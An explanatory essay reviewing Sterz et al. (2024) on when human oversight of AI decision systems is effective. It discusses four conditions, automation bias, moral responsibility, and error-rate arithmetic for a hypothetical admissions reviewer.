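# Sterz et al. (2024) on what makes human oversight of AI effective

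## Why the paper asked when human oversight works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person supervise an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers often rely on it where a system helps decide who gets a loan, a job, a visa or a university place. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked when this supervision works, which most of those laws had not addressed. They answered that the person needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job.

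Seven people wrote the paper. Sarah Sterz, Holger Hermanns and Sebastian Biewer work in computer science at Saarland University in Germany. Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also comes from philosophy. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg and Philip Meinel are legal scholars at TU Dresden, and Markus Langer is a psychologist at the University of Freiburg. According to TU Dresden's *Our Paper on Effective Human Oversight of AI at FAccT 2024* (2024), Sterz, Baum and Meinel presented the work in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024 at FAccT, a yearly computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper is conceptual and draws on existing research in these four fields rather than on a new experiment.

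### A person checking a ranking

Six of the seven authors had already worked on a concrete example of when human oversight works. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical large university that uses a tool to score applicants to its doctoral programme automatically. The tool scores applicants on their last university's place in an official ranking, their grade average and their result in a standardised test. An employee called Unica supervises it. She rejects anyone who scores below a fixed threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score, and the university wants her to watch especially for unfairness.

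In the example, 4,096 people apply, and one of them, Alexa, gets a score low enough for rejection. A second program, which Biewer and colleagues designed to help Unica, compares Alexa with an invented applicant who differs from her only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers. The scoring program gives the invented applicant a much higher score. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other university. Unica has therefore found a possible case of racial discrimination before Alexa is rejected because of it. Without the second program, Unica would have had to check every file for signs of unfairness by hand.

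The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used such a tool on its doctoral applications for seven years, according to Horizons' *No more AI for application assessments*. The algorithm favoured students from elite universities and reference letters with the words "best" and "research", and it marked applicants down for "good" and "technology". The department dropped it after a doctoral student criticised it on Twitter. The university insisted that at least one person had still assessed every application. Even if that is true, and those people may have corrected individual scores, the assurance doesn't show whether they did, and the public complaint about the pattern came from a student.

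Sterz and colleagues understand human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person (the legal term for a human being), typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. Unica might stop the tool while it is running, reverse a faulty score afterwards, or adjust its settings so that later scores improve. If her employer also asks her to track the tool's performance or make engineering decisions, those tasks are not oversight. Sterz and colleagues call someone in Unica's position an "oversight person". They avoid "human overseer" because a reviewer pointed out its connotations in the United States.

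Because the definition includes the word "typically", a supervisor with no authority still counts as exercising oversight, only badly. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites Sterz and colleagues for its definition but makes the ability to intervene part of it, so a powerless observer no longer counts. The looser wording suits the paper's question better because it allows a supervisor's role to be described as oversight even when that oversight fails.

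### Why spring 2024

In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, had not yet approved it when Sterz and colleagues finished their paper. The Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, including tools for university admission. It lists measures that should help but does not define "effective".

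Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already made this complaint about the draft in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He found that it required competent people with the authority to intervene but gave little guidance beyond that. Legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail. By August 2023, the responsible committee of the International Organization for Standardization had published 20 standards on AI, but Laux found nothing more in them about how to make oversight effective.

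The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, shows what can go wrong when a rule requires a human without specifying what the human should achieve. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A university can avoid that restriction by leaving the final decision to an employee, but Laux explains that the employee may then merely rubber-stamp what the machine proposes. European data protection authorities responded by asking for oversight that is "meaningful" and more than a token gesture. However, "meaningful" had no settled meaning, and neither did "effective", which Sterz and colleagues treat as a synonym.

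### The case against relying on people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) was the most thorough attack on such rules. It surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others, such as Canada's directive on automated decision-making, require that a human keep some discretion. A third group calls for "meaningful" human involvement.

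Green argues that oversight policies assume people can check algorithms, while the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. They follow bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. His second and more damaging point is that a requirement that does not work can still do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can justify a controversial tool by pointing to the person who will check it, and the vendor can point to the same person when something goes wrong. One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That safeguard relies on the judge's independence from the score, which the research puts in doubt.

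If Green is right, hiring Unica could leave applicants worse off than having no oversight, since the university might never have risked adopting the tool without her. Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence, and submit both to democratic public review before adopting anything. The dispute continues. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) reports Green telling the *Financial Times* that people in these jobs have tight schedules and many cases. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as the safeguard American policymakers now choose by default.

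Human oversight also involves an irony that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. To do so, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. The computer also processes more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Sterz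 and colleagues see the same irony in AI, for instance in parts of medical diagnostics, where experts supervise systems meant to overcome the experts' own imperfections.

The irony is strongest where the system is fast and the person has little to go on except its output. This is less true of admissions. Unica can spend an hour on one file, and the problem with Alexa's score becomes clear from who attends which university, information that was not among the tool's three inputs. A system can beat Unica on average and still make mistakes that she is in a good position to see, though she may not look for them.

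### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. Unica makes an error of omission if the tool scores Alexa too low and she misses the problem because no warning prompted her to look. She makes an error of commission if she follows the score even though the file in front of her contains evidence against it.

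Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental research and found automation bias in experienced people as well as novices. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They found a related complacency when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do in most office jobs. People don't have to be lazy for this to happen. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to focus on other things when a system is almost always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can develop into what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

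The EDPS briefing cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience. The briefing's other example is the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and frequently agreed with the tool. This is weaker evidence because the officers may have agreed with the tool when it was right, whereas the researchers in the mammogram study knew which suggestions were wrong.

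Some people make the opposite mistake. They trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate or fair outputs. Laux calls this under-reliance "algorithm aversion". Telling Unica to be more suspicious therefore isn't enough, because she would overturn more good scores as well as catch more bad ones. She needs a way to tell them apart, which depends as much on the tool and her working conditions as on her character. Laux adds that researchers still dispute the evidence on both biases.

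The evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators caught a system's errors, and they describe one arrangement that raised accuracy on certain tasks. The machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides alone; if it has several, a person picks one. The drawback is that the person cannot choose the right answer when it lies outside the set.

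### Defining effectiveness by an objective

Sterz and colleagues respond to this mixed record by asking when human oversight works, rather than whether it does. They hold that advocates and critics are arguing about effectiveness without having defined it. Legislators write "effective oversight" into law but can't say what would satisfy the requirement, and critics risk rejecting a useful safeguard because bad versions of it fail. Sterz and colleagues conclude that no productive discussion is possible without a concrete idea of effectiveness.

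This criticism seems right about the legislators but a little unfair to Green, who does have an informal standard. He thinks people should be able to perform the functions that a policy gives them, and his evidence is that they usually can't. Still, a definition would help him too, because his remedy is to make agencies prove that their oversight works, and somebody has to decide what would count as proof.

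Sterz and colleagues base their definition on the purpose of oversight. People want oversight to be useful, so its effectiveness should depend on how well it achieves its objective. They choose risk reduction as the objective, which is also the aim the AI Act gives human oversight. They set aside several others: more accurate decisions, a more trustworthy system, the trust people place in it, human autonomy, accountability and responsibility, and legal liability. They grant that starting from one of these might lead to a different definition, but at first sight they see no inherent conflict between their proposal and the other aims.

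Reducing risk can conflict with improving accuracy. Suppose the university's tool predicts who will finish a doctorate, and predicts slightly better because it uses the ranking of an applicant's old university. If Unica corrects for the ranking, she lowers the risk of discrimination but may also lower the accuracy. Oversight can even more easily raise trust without reducing risk. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop, perhaps even if that human achieves nothing. A university that wanted only trust might therefore get it even if Unica had no power. To reduce the risk to applicants, she must have a way to act on a bad score, know about it, be capable of using it, and want to use it.

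## The four conditions and the link to moral responsibility

Sterz and colleagues turn these four needs into numbered definitions. Definitions 3.1 to 3.4 apply to any "agent", meaning anyone who acts, and Definition 3.5 applies to an oversight person.

- Definition 3.1 (causal power): the agent is able to create "a sufficient causal connection" to the part of the world that matters.
- Definition 3.2 (epistemic access): the agent has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
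- Definition 3.3 (self-control): in the situation they face, the agent "can decide for any path of action" and then carries out what they decided.
- Definition 3.4 (fitting intentions): the agent's intentions fit their role or some other relevant standard.
- Definition 3.5 (effectiveness): an oversight person is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

By writing "if and only if", Sterz et al. claim that an overseer must meet all four conditions to be effective, and that meeting all four is enough.

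### What each condition means

For an oversight person, causal power means power over the system or its effects, and especially over the risk. How much is needed depends on the system. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button or a way to take manual control. For a tool like the university's, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough if the supervisor can overwrite or disregard the output and then report the problem to the provider. A mere observer has no causal power, and neither does a person with only "pseudo-options", which are controls that seem to make a difference but don't. The paper's examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where, by default, nobody takes the person's actions into account. Unica's override might work perfectly, for instance, but it would give no causal power if a dean restored the original scores every evening. Real options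 count even if they are unattractive, so a supervisor who could halt a whole production line for fun does have causal power.

Epistemic access is the oversight person's knowledge of what the system is doing, what state it is in, which risks and benefits it brings, how they can influence it, and which possible result would be best. Above all, they must know of an action that would reduce the risk. Sometimes this takes social or cultural knowledge, as it did when Unica noticed who attends which university. An oversight person may be unsure about some things and ignorant of others, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

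An oversight person needs to know about the system as well as the case at hand, because someone who judges the case correctly may still defer to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers, because its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had correctly identified it as civilian, but their captains didn't object because they wrongly assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis defence system was giving its crew better information.

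Self-control requires the right state of mind, freedom to act, and the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Drugs, seizures and severe lack of sleep can also take self-control away. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates the condition as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention, which leaves out the ability to decide. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) shows why that ability matters. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had decided to, but she could not have decided to. An overseer who cannot bring himself to contradict a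 computer is in much the same position, because he would press a working override button if he decided to, but he cannot make that decision.

Quick reactions are a borderline case. Suppose a supervisor sees that a robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a real but very fast decision, so the supervisor has self-control. In a footnote, they allow for another reading, on which the supervisor reacted instinctively without deciding. The supervisor would then lack self-control and would not be effective, even though the worker is safe. Changing "can decide" to "could decide" would avoid that result, but they keep "can" so they don't have to discuss what "could" would involve.

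To have fitting intentions, an oversight person must intend to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other things, such as the interests of the system's users. Someone who switched the admissions tool off every morning would remove its risks but would probably not meet this standard. Someone with no motivation or a conflicting interest would probably not meet it either. The worst case in the paper is a racist who supervises an admissions system and overwrites its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His power, knowledge and self-control all make him more dangerous. Because the condition concerns intentions rather than deeper motives, an employee who cares nothing about applicants and corrects unfair scores only to earn a bonus seems able to meet it.

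### Removing one condition at a time

The example of Unica and Alexa, the applicant whose score was too low, shows how oversight can fail when one condition is missing. If Unica lacks causal power, she finds the problem and enters a correction, but the dean restores the old score that evening and the university rejects Alexa. If she lacks epistemic access, her corrections would count, but she has no second program to warn her. She sees a low score next to a low-ranked university, finds nothing odd, and approves the rejection in good faith. If she lacks fitting intentions, she understands what is wrong but lets the rejection stand because her boss judges her by how fast she clears files.

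Self-control is harder to isolate, because a person who loses attention usually loses knowledge too. If Unica dozes off over Alexa's file, she never learns that the score is wrong, so her lack of epistemic access already explains the failure. The same is true of the bored fleet supervisor. A slip would be a clearer case. Suppose that late at night, after several thousand files, Unica sees the warning, understands it and decides to hold the file, but presses "confirm" out of habit and is too tired to notice. She has a working override, the relevant knowledge and good intentions, but lacks self-control.

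Sterz and colleagues defend self-control as a separate condition by pointing out that a person can have it without having causal power or epistemic access. That is true, but to show that the list needs self-control, they would have to describe someone who has causal power and epistemic access but lacks self-control. They also suggest that self-control is in many situations an "antecedent" of the other two. If it always were, anyone with the other two would already have self-control, and listing it would be redundant. Unica's slip provides the missing example as long as causal power means that a working option exists and self-control means that the person can use it, which is how they informally explain the two conditions.

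In all four versions, Alexa gets the same letter, and the university can truthfully tell her that a person reviewed her application. But the remedies differ. Training Unica to recognise discrimination would help if she lacked knowledge, but not if the dean were the problem.

### Competence, degrees and vague words

Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because the four conditions already cover it. They explain that a person is competent at a task, roughly, if they know what to do and are able to do it. Competence still makes a person more likely to gain and keep the necessary knowledge and self-control and to use their power well. But it can't guarantee effectiveness, since even an excellent admissions officer whose corrections never take effect can't protect anyone.

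Effectiveness also comes in degrees. Unica oversees the tool more effectively with an hour per file than with five minutes. When Sterz and colleagues call someone "effective", they mean effective enough for the context, so the same conduct may be effective in one context but not in another. They therefore defend vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting", calling the vagueness "not a drawback but rather an essential feature". A definition that fixed one level of knowledge for every system would require too much in some jobs and too little in others.

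This is a fair defence of leaving the level open, but someone still has to set it for each job. Sterz and colleagues say that how much is enough is an important question, but one far beyond their scope. Near the end of the paper, they also list vagueness among its limitations and recommend involving people who know the task well and interdisciplinary teams. They don't explain how to compare two people with different strengths, such as a well-informed reviewer with a weak veto and a poorly informed one with a strong veto.

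### The formula

The link to moral responsibility starts from a common idea in philosophy. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, one of the works that Sterz and colleagues cite, most accounts share at least three conditions for holding someone responsible. There should be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the person must know about and be able to consider the possible consequences, and the person must be able to choose freely. Sterz and colleagues also draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Their argument runs as follows:

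1. A person oversees a system effectively if and only if all four conditions hold.
2. A person is morally responsible for some aspect of the world if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it.
3. So the effective oversight persons are exactly those who are morally responsible and whose intentions fit their role.

Sterz et al. summarize the link as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". The racist reviewer is morally responsible but not effective. While the dean undoes her work, Unica is neither responsible nor effective, so the university can't fairly use her as a scapegoat. More than one party can be responsible for the same risk. If the university also had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it, the university and Unica would both be responsible. Sterz et al. warn against treating their account of responsibility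 as a blueprint for the law.

The argument is valid, so any weakness lies in its premises. The second premise is stronger than its source because it treats conditions that most accounts share "at least" as sufficient. It also replaces an actual causal connection with the power to create one. That makes sense for oversight, where someone must be in place before anything goes wrong, but it blurs two meanings of "responsible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a person's duties from whether others can properly hold that person accountable for what happened. The formula captures accountability rather than duty. Unica still has a duty to applicants when the dean undoes her work, and she should at least complain, but she isn't accountable for Alexa's rejection.

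*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), which Sterz and Langer worked on, also offers some evidence on how responsible people feel. In the experiment, 274 people each watched ten videos of a delivery drone in difficulty and had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. A simulated AI system left some participants six actions to choose from, and others four, two or one. It kept the correct action available in every video but the last, where every action led to a crash. People with only one action felt less responsible afterwards, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one action also chose most accurately, as one would expect, since the AI system had left them only the correct action in nine of the ten videos.

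Faas and colleagues think their results fit the philosophical account, because people without a meaningful choice also reported knowing less and having less causal influence. The support is modest, since their questionnaire measured felt responsibility, and people can feel responsible for things they could not have changed. Faas and colleagues worry about this because a designer might add a pseudo-option just to make the supervisor feel there is a choice.

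### Are the four conditions enough?

Sterz and colleagues raise the problem of reflexes themselves, and they answer the complaint about vagueness. They do not discuss the objections that follow.

To support their definition, Sterz et al. argue that a human can usually reduce a risk reliably only if a suitable action is available and the person can perform it, knows about the risk and the action, and wants to reduce the risk. This supports the claim that the four conditions are necessary, but Definition 3.5 also claims that they are sufficient. One could argue for sufficiency by saying that a person who knows what to do, wants to do it and is able to do it will normally do it. But there are exceptions. Unica may meet all four conditions on Monday, plan to correct Alexa's score on Tuesday, and forget until the letters have gone out. She could have decided to act, as Definition 3.3 requires,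 but the definitions don't guarantee that she will act.

Sterz et al. are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that a responsible oversight person with fitting intentions is "generally suitable" for reducing risks. This is much easier to accept than a guarantee, and it is probably the best way to read Definition 3.5. On this reading, the definition describes a person who is well placed to reduce risks but can still fail.

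This account of epistemic access may also be circular. Sterz and colleagues say that a person has enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their objectives. The objective here is to reduce risk, and effectiveness is supposed to mean the ability to reduce it. If we can only tell whether Unica knew enough by seeing whether she succeeded, then saying she failed because she lacked epistemic access doesn't explain her failure.

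This seems to be a danger in applying the definition rather than a fatal flaw. "Enough fuel for the trip" also depends on the goal, yet a driver can work out the amount before leaving. The university could likewise decide in advance that Unica must know the tool's three inputs, the make-up of the universities in the ranking, and how to correct a score. It could then check whether she knows these things without waiting for her to succeed or fail. But the definition sets no threshold, so somebody has to set one for every system. If nobody does, people will be tempted to set it after an accident, when every supervisor seems to have known too little.

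### Ignorance through neglect

If Unica skipped the session that explained the second program's warnings and so misunderstood the one about Alexa, she would lack sufficient knowledge. Under the paper's definition, she would then not be morally responsible for letting the rejection through, which seems too lenient. The paper's examples of lost self-control raise the same problem, since a supervisor who turned up drunk would not be responsible for what he missed.

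The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a similar case. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a wall button that he mistakes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. If John had thrown away his operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not excuse him, or at least not completely. He would be to blame for the injury because he was already to blame for staying ignorant.

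Sterz and colleagues could borrow this idea. Their definition can cover past events, so one could apply it to the day of the training session, when Unica had the power to attend and was in control of herself. If she didn't know what skipping it might lead to, one has to look for an even earlier failure. Philosophers such as Zimmerman and Rosen conclude that the search must end with someone who knowingly did wrong, which would excuse many careless people. FitzPatrick replies that it can also end in laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity, if one could reasonably have expected better of the person. His answer seems more useful for oversight, where an employer can reasonably expect people to attend their training.

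However, this view conflicts with the formula. Suppose Unica has since changed her ways. When she reaches Alexa's file, she sincerely wants to prevent discrimination but still doesn't understand the warning. On FitzPatrick's view, she may well be responsible for the mistake, and she also has fitting intentions. The formula then implies that she is effective, but she isn't. Sterz et al. can either keep their strict account of responsibility and excuse neglect, or accept the more common view and give up the formula. Definition 3.5 is unaffected either way because it doesn't mention responsibility.

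Baum and Langer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later took a different approach. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. A person is answerable if others may ask them to explain and justify what they did. On this account, people can be answerable without being at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Unica would have to answer for skipping the session whether or not she deserved blame. This handles neglect better, but it uses a different notion of responsibility from the 2024 formula.

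### Which kind of control?

In a footnote to Definition 3.3, Sterz and colleagues say that by self-control they mean "guidance control", a term from Fischer and Ravizza. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with two cars. In an ordinary car, a driver who turns right could also have turned left. Fischer calls the power to go either way "regulative control". The other car has a hidden steering fault that would make it go right even if the driver tried to go another way. The driver wants to turn right, does so, and never notices the fault. He has guidance control, because he steers the car in the normal way for his own reasons, but he lacks regulative control. Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

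"Can decide for any path of action" sounds much more like regulative control. Oversight needs at least two open paths, leaving the system alone and stepping in, and a person who can take either has regulative control. Counting only the paths that are really open would therefore reconcile the footnote with the definition for the driver of the faulty car, who has just one path and can take it, but not for oversight. The definition requires more than the footnote suggests, as it should for oversight.

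Requiring causal power may be asking too much for responsibility. Suppose a reviewer confirms Alexa's rejection although he knows it is unfair. Unknown to him, his override button doesn't work, and the university would have rejected her whatever he pressed. For Sterz and colleagues, he has only a pseudo-option, so he lacks causal power and is not responsible for the outcome. Fischer would probably hold him responsible, just as he holds the driver responsible for turning right. Philosophers disagree about this. Susan Wolf argues that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise doesn't, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism finds no clear winner in the wider debate. Sterz and colleagues can side with Wolf about blame, but then they shouldn't cite guidance control as what they mean.

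Sterz et al. admit in another footnote that replacing "can" with "could" in Definition 3.3 would require them to change the formula to exclude reflexive movements. Otherwise, the supervisor who stopped the robot with an instinctive jolt would count as effective, although it would be odd to call him morally responsible for a movement he never decided to make.

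## Judging oversight by its results

Sterz and colleagues wanted their definition to be useful in practice, so they drew up a table of 16 factors that could affect someone like Unica. "Facilitators" should promote one or more of the four conditions, and "inhibitors" should hinder them. Five factors concern the system's technical design, six concern the individual, and five concern the environment. The entries are listed below by condition.

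| Condition | Facilitators | Inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | intervention options, system adaptability, training, domain expertise | time pressure |
| Epistemic access | system adaptability, system understandability, interpretability of inputs and outputs, preselection of outputs to review, training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, motivation, adequate job design, independent thinking, accountability | exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure |
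| Self-control | training, conscientiousness, motivation, adequate job design, accountability | exhaustion, automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | training, conscientiousness, motivation, adequate job design, accountability (in some cases) | exhaustion, automation bias, role conflicts, accountability (in other cases) |

In preselection, a tool sets aside the outputs that are obviously fair, so the person has fewer to check. This gives Unica more time for each remaining file, but if the tool wrongly clears an unfair score, she never sees it.

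Independent thinking matters because people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the evidence that supports it. A judge who sees a high risk score may find the defendant more dangerous. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to reduce the effect, although they then like the system less. Another remedy is to hide the output until they have made up their minds.

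A role conflict arises when the oversight person also uses the system for another job. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. Training would do little to resolve this conflict, but giving the two jobs to different people might help.

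Time pressure can undermine two conditions at once. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and someone whose override button works only for a split second may not press it in time. The table doesn't list time pressure under self-control, although a rushed reviewer also seems more likely to press the wrong button.

Accountability, meaning an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, can help or harm oversight. If Unica expects questions about her decisions, she will probably read the files more carefully. But if she must file a report for every score she overrides but none she accepts, she may accept a score she believes is wrong because she doubts she could defend changing it. The obvious remedy is to ask her to justify some acceptances too.

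The table is less helpful for telling the conditions apart. Fourteen of the 16 factors affect epistemic access, and all seven that affect self-control also affect fitting intentions. A manager who finds Unica exhausted therefore can't tell from the table which condition is failing. Sterz and colleagues concede that the condition a factor affects sometimes depends on the context, and that parts of the mapping need "considerable empirical research". For example, the table lists training as promoting all four conditions, but they describe the evidence for its benefits as inconsistent in their literature review. The entries are hypotheses, and testing them requires a measure of whether oversight improved.

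### Effective if harm falls

A rival view judges oversight by the most direct measure, harm. Oversight is effective if less harm occurs with the reviewer than without, whatever the reviewer knows or intends. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) say that effective oversight "reliably reduces the risks" of using a system. They argue that this depends on reliably detecting errors, among which they count unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

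In its September 2025 briefing, the EDPS also judges oversight by its results, but it distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, which Sterz and colleagues treat as synonyms. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person is actively involved, is in a position to monitor the system properly, and improves its decisions. Oversight is "effective" if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The first definition is mostly about the person's role and the second is about results. This distinction is useful, but the EDPS blurs it by requiring better decisions in both.

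In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the system do better together than either would alone.

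Langer and Baum, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sterz, are also among the authors of this framework. It grew out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. A working group that included Sterz, Baum and Langer concluded there that oversight is "effective only when these risks are sufficiently reduced". The group still listed epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, but as factors that "shape" effectiveness. In 2024 the four conditions were what effectiveness consisted of, and a year later they were among its causes. (The summary of a talk by Langer and Sterz at the same seminar has only three conditions, with self-control folded into "control and power".)

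If the four conditions are causes of effective oversight, a human overseer could meet all of them and still fail to reduce harm, and only measuring the harm would reveal this.

### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose the admissions tool produces 1,000 scores, of which 50 are wrong. Unica catches and corrects 70% of the wrong scores. She also overrides 10% of the 950 correct scores, and each of those becomes a new error.

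The reviewer leaves 15 of the 50 original errors in place and introduces 95 new ones, which makes 110. She more than doubles the number of errors, although most people would call her fairly competent for catching 70% of errors and leaving 90% of good scores alone. This happens because good scores are 19 times as common as bad ones.

Her oversight reduces the number of wrong scores only if she corrects more scores than she spoils. She corrects 35, so she must spoil fewer than 35 of the 950 correct ones, a false-alarm rate below about 3.7%. If the provider improved the tool so that only 10 scores in 1,000 were wrong, the limit would drop to about 0.7%, because a more accurate system is harder for a reviewer to improve on.

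Langer, Baum and Schlicker analyse this kind of task with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias, whereas a simple error count combines them. Suppose Unica finds each file suspicious to some degree. Wrong scores look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell the groups apart, and her response bias is how suspicious a file must look before she overrides the score.

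In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Sensitivity is then the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.70) − z(0.10) ≈ 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Suppose Unica's sensitivity stays at 1.8 but she becomes much more reluctant to override, so she spoils only 1% of the good scores. She then catches only about 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 35 errors uncaught and adds nine or ten new ones, for a total of about 44. This is slightly better than having no reviewer, and no other threshold would do noticeably better.

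To do better, she needs higher sensitivity, which might come from a clearer display or a better understanding of the tool. If better information let her catch 70% of the wrong scores while spoiling only 2% of the good ones, the total would fall to 34.

The example treats all errors as equally bad, but some may do more harm than others. Suppose a wrong score means that the university rejects someone because of race, while a wrong override only sends a file to a second reader. Unica corrects 35 errors and introduces 95, so her work reduces total harm if each error she corrects does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as each one she introduces. Judging oversight by its results therefore still involves a value judgement about which results matter more.

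The count also leaves out any effect on next year's errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from "systemic" oversight, which uses patterns across many cases to redesign or retrain the system. If all 50 wrong scores came from the university ranking and Unica got the provider to fix it, she might prevent far more errors than she introduced this year.

### What does she lack?

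Sterz and colleagues could reply that a reviewer who spoils 95 good scores doesn't know enough to tell good scores from bad ones, so she lacks epistemic access and was never effective by their definition.

That may be right, but it raises the circularity problem again, since nobody would have known it without the count. Unica understands the tool, has read the file and can name an action that would reduce the risk. The 3.7% threshold comes from how often the tool is wrong and how often she catches its errors, and nobody could work it out from a description of her knowledge.

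With the same sensitivity, the overseer could do slight good or serious harm, depending on her threshold for overriding the tool. She may override too often because she overestimates how often the tool is wrong, which is a gap in her knowledge, or because she fears blame for discrimination and gives too little weight to everyone else, which is a fault in her intentions. Sterz and colleagues also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel "needed", which would produce false alarms too.

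Judging oversight requires both an outcome test, to show that something is wrong, and the four conditions, to explain what it is. In a case from the EDPS briefing, the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Some predictions may have been too generous, so a lower grade was not necessarily an error. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The results alone would suggest that the oversight failed, but the group's lack of causal power explains why better-informed advisers would not have helped.

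An outcome test can also give the wrong answer. Imagine a yes-or-no system that is wrong 600 times in 1,000, and a reviewer who reverses every decision without reading it. Errors fall from 600 to 400. Judged by results alone, this oversight is effective, and it will stay effective as long as the system stays bad. It isn't effective by the definition of Sterz and colleagues, because the reviewer knows nothing about the cases. Their answer seems better, since this reviewer would do great damage once the provider repaired the system.

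### What recent studies measured

To settle the matter, a study would have to record, in a real job, whether the four conditions were met, which errors the overseers caught and which they introduced. The recent studies each supply part of this evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, argues that most research either tests people on artificial checking tasks or stays conceptual.

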